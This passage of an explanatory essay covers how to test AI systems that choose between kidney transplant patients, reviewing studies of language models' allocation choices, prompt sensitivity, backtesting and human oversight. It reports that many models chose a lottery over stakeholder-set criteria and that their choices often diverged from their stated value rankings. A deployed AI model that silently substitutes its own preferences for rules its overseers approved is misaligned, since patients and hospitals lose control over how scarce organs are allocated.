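The model needs a separate test on unusual patients, because randomly chosen test pairs resemble the pairs used for fitting. The developer could fit the model to patients with zero to two dependents and test it on patients with three or more. This would reveal the errors of the linear model from the earlier example, which was furthest off for a patient with six dependents. The test requires no extra data if the survey already includes such patients.

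### Asking people whether the model is right about them

Respondents can also check the model's rules directly. *From Weights to Words* had each participant rate predictions from two models, where possible on pairs that the models disagreed about. These pairs are more informative than random ones, on which two decent models will usually agree.

As the films study showed, people may prefer one description of themselves over another even when it predicts their choices no better. The developer could therefore use a decoy, showing each participant one summary based on their own answers and one based on another respondent's, and asking which is theirs. With 100 participants, about 50 would pick correctly by chance, so anything up to about 60 would be weak evidence that the summaries capture individual views.

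It would also help to show people a surprising decision that follows from the model's rules, such as a patient who has waited 15 years losing to someone who has waited one. A participant who accepts the rule "dependents matter most" may reject that result. The developer would then have to find out whether the model is wrong or the participant has only now seen what their view implies.

### How language models choose between patients

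Even after people approve a set of rules, the software may not follow them. A scoring formula is easy to check because it always gives the same result for the same numbers. But a language model already has preferences from its earlier training, which may differ from the ones the designer wanted to build in.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. The models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people did, but disagreed with people about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku even favored patients with fewer dependents. On the repeated pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, the models agreed with people about the easy pairs, but on several of the disputed pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to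 life years and future working hours, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On one set of 14 questions, minority answers made up 17% of people's responses but at most about 6% of any model's. The researchers see this as a failure to represent moral disagreement. This concern is fair if the model presents its choice as the only reasonable one. But asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, and patients have good reason to want a system that treats identical cases alike.

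When given the option to flip a coin, most models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less often than people did. Other wordings, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on the first 30 answers from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's last ten. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

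| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the best language model did only about as well as a decision tree, which takes less computing power to run and is easier to inspect. A hospital that chooses between patients using three listed features has little reason to use a language model. The test was also fairly easy, since the same people gave the later answers, to the same kind of question.

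Fine-tuned models did start flipping coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flipped in, say, 30% of cases, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on about 70% of its flips, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how often people are undecided without learning when. A designer who used these flips to decide which cases to pass to a human would pass on many of the wrong ones.

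### Newer models prefer a lottery

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 more language models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their allocation question, two patients needed a kidney and differed only in that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. The scenario ruled out any difference in medical benefit. The kidney could go to either patient or be allocated at random.

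| Measure | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | About 16% |
| Leaves it to chance | About 29% | 82.6% |
| Finds it unfair to decide by the habit (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

In a related set of questions, the models rated patients' responsibility for their behavior at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people did (4.42), but they did not base their decision about who got the kidney on that responsibility. Letting the models reason at length before answering made them choose the lottery slightly more often.

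This looks like the opposite of the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases, because the earlier patients differed in ways many people consider relevant, such as age and dependents, while these patients differed only in blame. Wording alone doesn't explain the result, since five models in a follow-up still chose "flip a coin" 73.5% of the time and "decline to choose" 59.1% of the time. But most of the models were also different, so the cleanest test would be to put the old questions to the new models.

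*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) similarly found that 11 models, including GPT-5, tended to put distributing medical resources equally ahead of benefiting patients.

The models may well be right not to count past behavior, since Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus in favor of allocating organs by it. But if a hospital's stakeholders have decided that heavy drinking should count, and the software instead uses an undisclosed lottery, the survey has had no effect. To check for this, a developer could collect cases where the stakeholders' rules and the original language model give different answers, then see which of the two the finished system follows.

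### When the question changes the answer

Tests of a language model can also mislead, because its measured values depend on how the tester asks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They made one ranking by asking the model which of two values mattered more in general, and another from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings matched, with and without the neutral answers "equal preference" and "depends".

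| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher, about 0.7 for the same model |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models were the same in every row. An evaluator using only the second method would conclude that many of them act on their stated values, while one using only the third would conclude that they don't.

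The low correlations in the third row suggest that many of these models have no clear order of priorities in these dilemmas, not that they act against their values. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, so those models' rankings rested on the few choices that remained. Forced choices had hidden this lack of clear priorities, as they do with people.

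When the researchers also wrote each model's own ranking into its instructions, its choices often matched the ranking less well. A developer who pastes the public's priorities into a chatbot's instructions therefore can't assume the chatbot will act on them.

Even a yes-or-no question can distort the result. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes that action. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this with 1.35 million answers from ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The model's answers depended mostly on the word and where that word appeared on the page.

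GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed to have almost no such bias when Huang simply reversed the question. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model strongly favored whichever answer affirmed the question. Ratings on a scale and free-text answers agreed fairly well with each other (median correlation 0.87), so they are probably safer ways to measure a model's view.

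Other changes to the prompt also affect a model's verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the format of the question reversed roughly 22–28% of verdicts, while changing the content of the story reversed about 12%. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant, unpleasant text made models up to 30% less likely to follow a moral rule in clear cases. Real patient records contain plenty of irrelevant text. Before using a language model, a developer should swap the order of the patients, reword the question and add irrelevant details, then count how many decisions change.

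Both people's and machines' moral answers depend on the form of the question. But a developer can keep the wording constant for a machine, and can avoid most of the problem by using a scoring formula.

### Rehearsing on past cases

After these checks, the developer can run the system on a hospital's old records. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) did this for part of the US kidney system in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. Coordinators offer each deceased donor's kidney to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted, partly because kidneys deteriorate during the search. Coordinators can skip down the list to place a kidney faster, but this passes over higher-priority patients.

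The system estimates the chance, p, that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the list risks wasting the kidney, and the expected harm is 1 − p. Skipping risks passing people over needlessly, and the expected harm is β × p, where β is how bad a needless skip is compared with keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list. Skipping is better when p is below 1/(1 + β).

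The researchers mainly used β = 0.5, which puts the cutoff at 67%. With β = 1, it would be 50%. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would skip the list with β = 0.5 but not with β = 1. The value of β is a moral preference. The researchers chose it themselves, but a hospital could ask its stakeholders instead.

The system acts only when its uncertainty about p couldn't change the decision. On 21,574 past kidneys, it settled 93.5% of cases and set aside the rest for review. A preference model could work the same way, acting only when every plausible set of weights favors the same patient. The developer should then report both the model's accuracy and the share of cases it leaves to staff. In the earlier example, where one case in five is hard, a model could be 99% accurate on the cases it decides while leaving every hard one to doctors.

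Past records are an incomplete test because they show what coordinators did, which may not be what they should have done. Pollack and colleagues estimate that the system could flag up to 43.9% of discarded kidneys for faster placement, but nobody knows how many of those would have gone to a patient. The study also used a second, more complex model to decide the cases set aside for review, so it doesn't show how well people would handle them.

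They also had an AI agent check 113 of the system's rules against medical research and mark each one to keep, reconsider or send for review. A similar audit of survey-based rules could catch, for example, a penalty for drinking that is based on a false belief about transplant survival.

The next step could be a silent trial, in which the system records its choices on live cases while staff decide as usual. This would show whether the hospital has the data the model needs and whether the system is fast enough, without putting patients at risk.

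### Acceptance, appeals and stopping

The people affected also have to accept the system. Pollack and colleagues cite a study of 23 healthcare professionals who were considering AI for allocating resources. The professionals worried that greater efficiency would mean less fairness and transparency, and wanted AI to support clinical judgment, with people reviewing its decisions. Most of the 20 laypeople interviewed about kidney allocation also wanted substantial human oversight.

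These are small groups, and general opinions about AI don't show whether people would accept a particular rule. Patients on the waiting list have the most at stake. In a survey, researchers could show them the rule with examples of who would gain and who would lose, then ask whether they could accept it even if it placed other patients ahead of them. Researchers could also ask whether the system should make the decision or only advise a doctor.

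Human oversight needs testing too, since a doctor who approves every recommendation adds little protection. During the silent trial, the developer could show staff some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

A patient might appeal because their record is wrong, because the system didn't follow its rule, or because the rule itself is unfair. A hospital can settle the first two kinds of appeal, but the third should go to a body that can change the rule and didn't build the system. Because a kidney has to reach someone quickly, an appeal will usually come too late to change who gets it, but it can still correct the patient's place in line for the next one.

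Before the hospital sees any results, it should decide which ones would stop deployment, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. The limits below are only examples.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| In disputed cases, the model predicts no better than always choosing the popular patient | Don't deploy it |
| Swapping the order of the patients changes more than 1 decision in 100 | Don't deploy it |
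| Most patients on the waiting list say they couldn't accept the rule | Don't deploy it, however accurate it is |
| Staff miss more than 1 in 10 planted errors | Don't rely on staff approval as a safeguard |
| Deaths on the waiting list rise by more than chance would explain | Return to the old rule |
| A group's chance of a transplant falls below an agreed minimum | Return to the old rule and investigate |

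A supervised trial could then let the system advise on real decisions. None of the studies described here did this. The kidney surveys used hypothetical patients, Pollack and colleagues used past records, and the comparison of heart transplant policies was a simulation. The US lung score is in real use, but fewer deaths don't show that it follows the public's preferences.

Even a successful trial could miss rare failures. If a system makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a hospital that uses it for 100 transplants has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. It would need about 300 transplants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Hospitals would therefore have to pool their results and keep monitoring the system after the trial. Someone other than the developer would also have to be able to switch it off.
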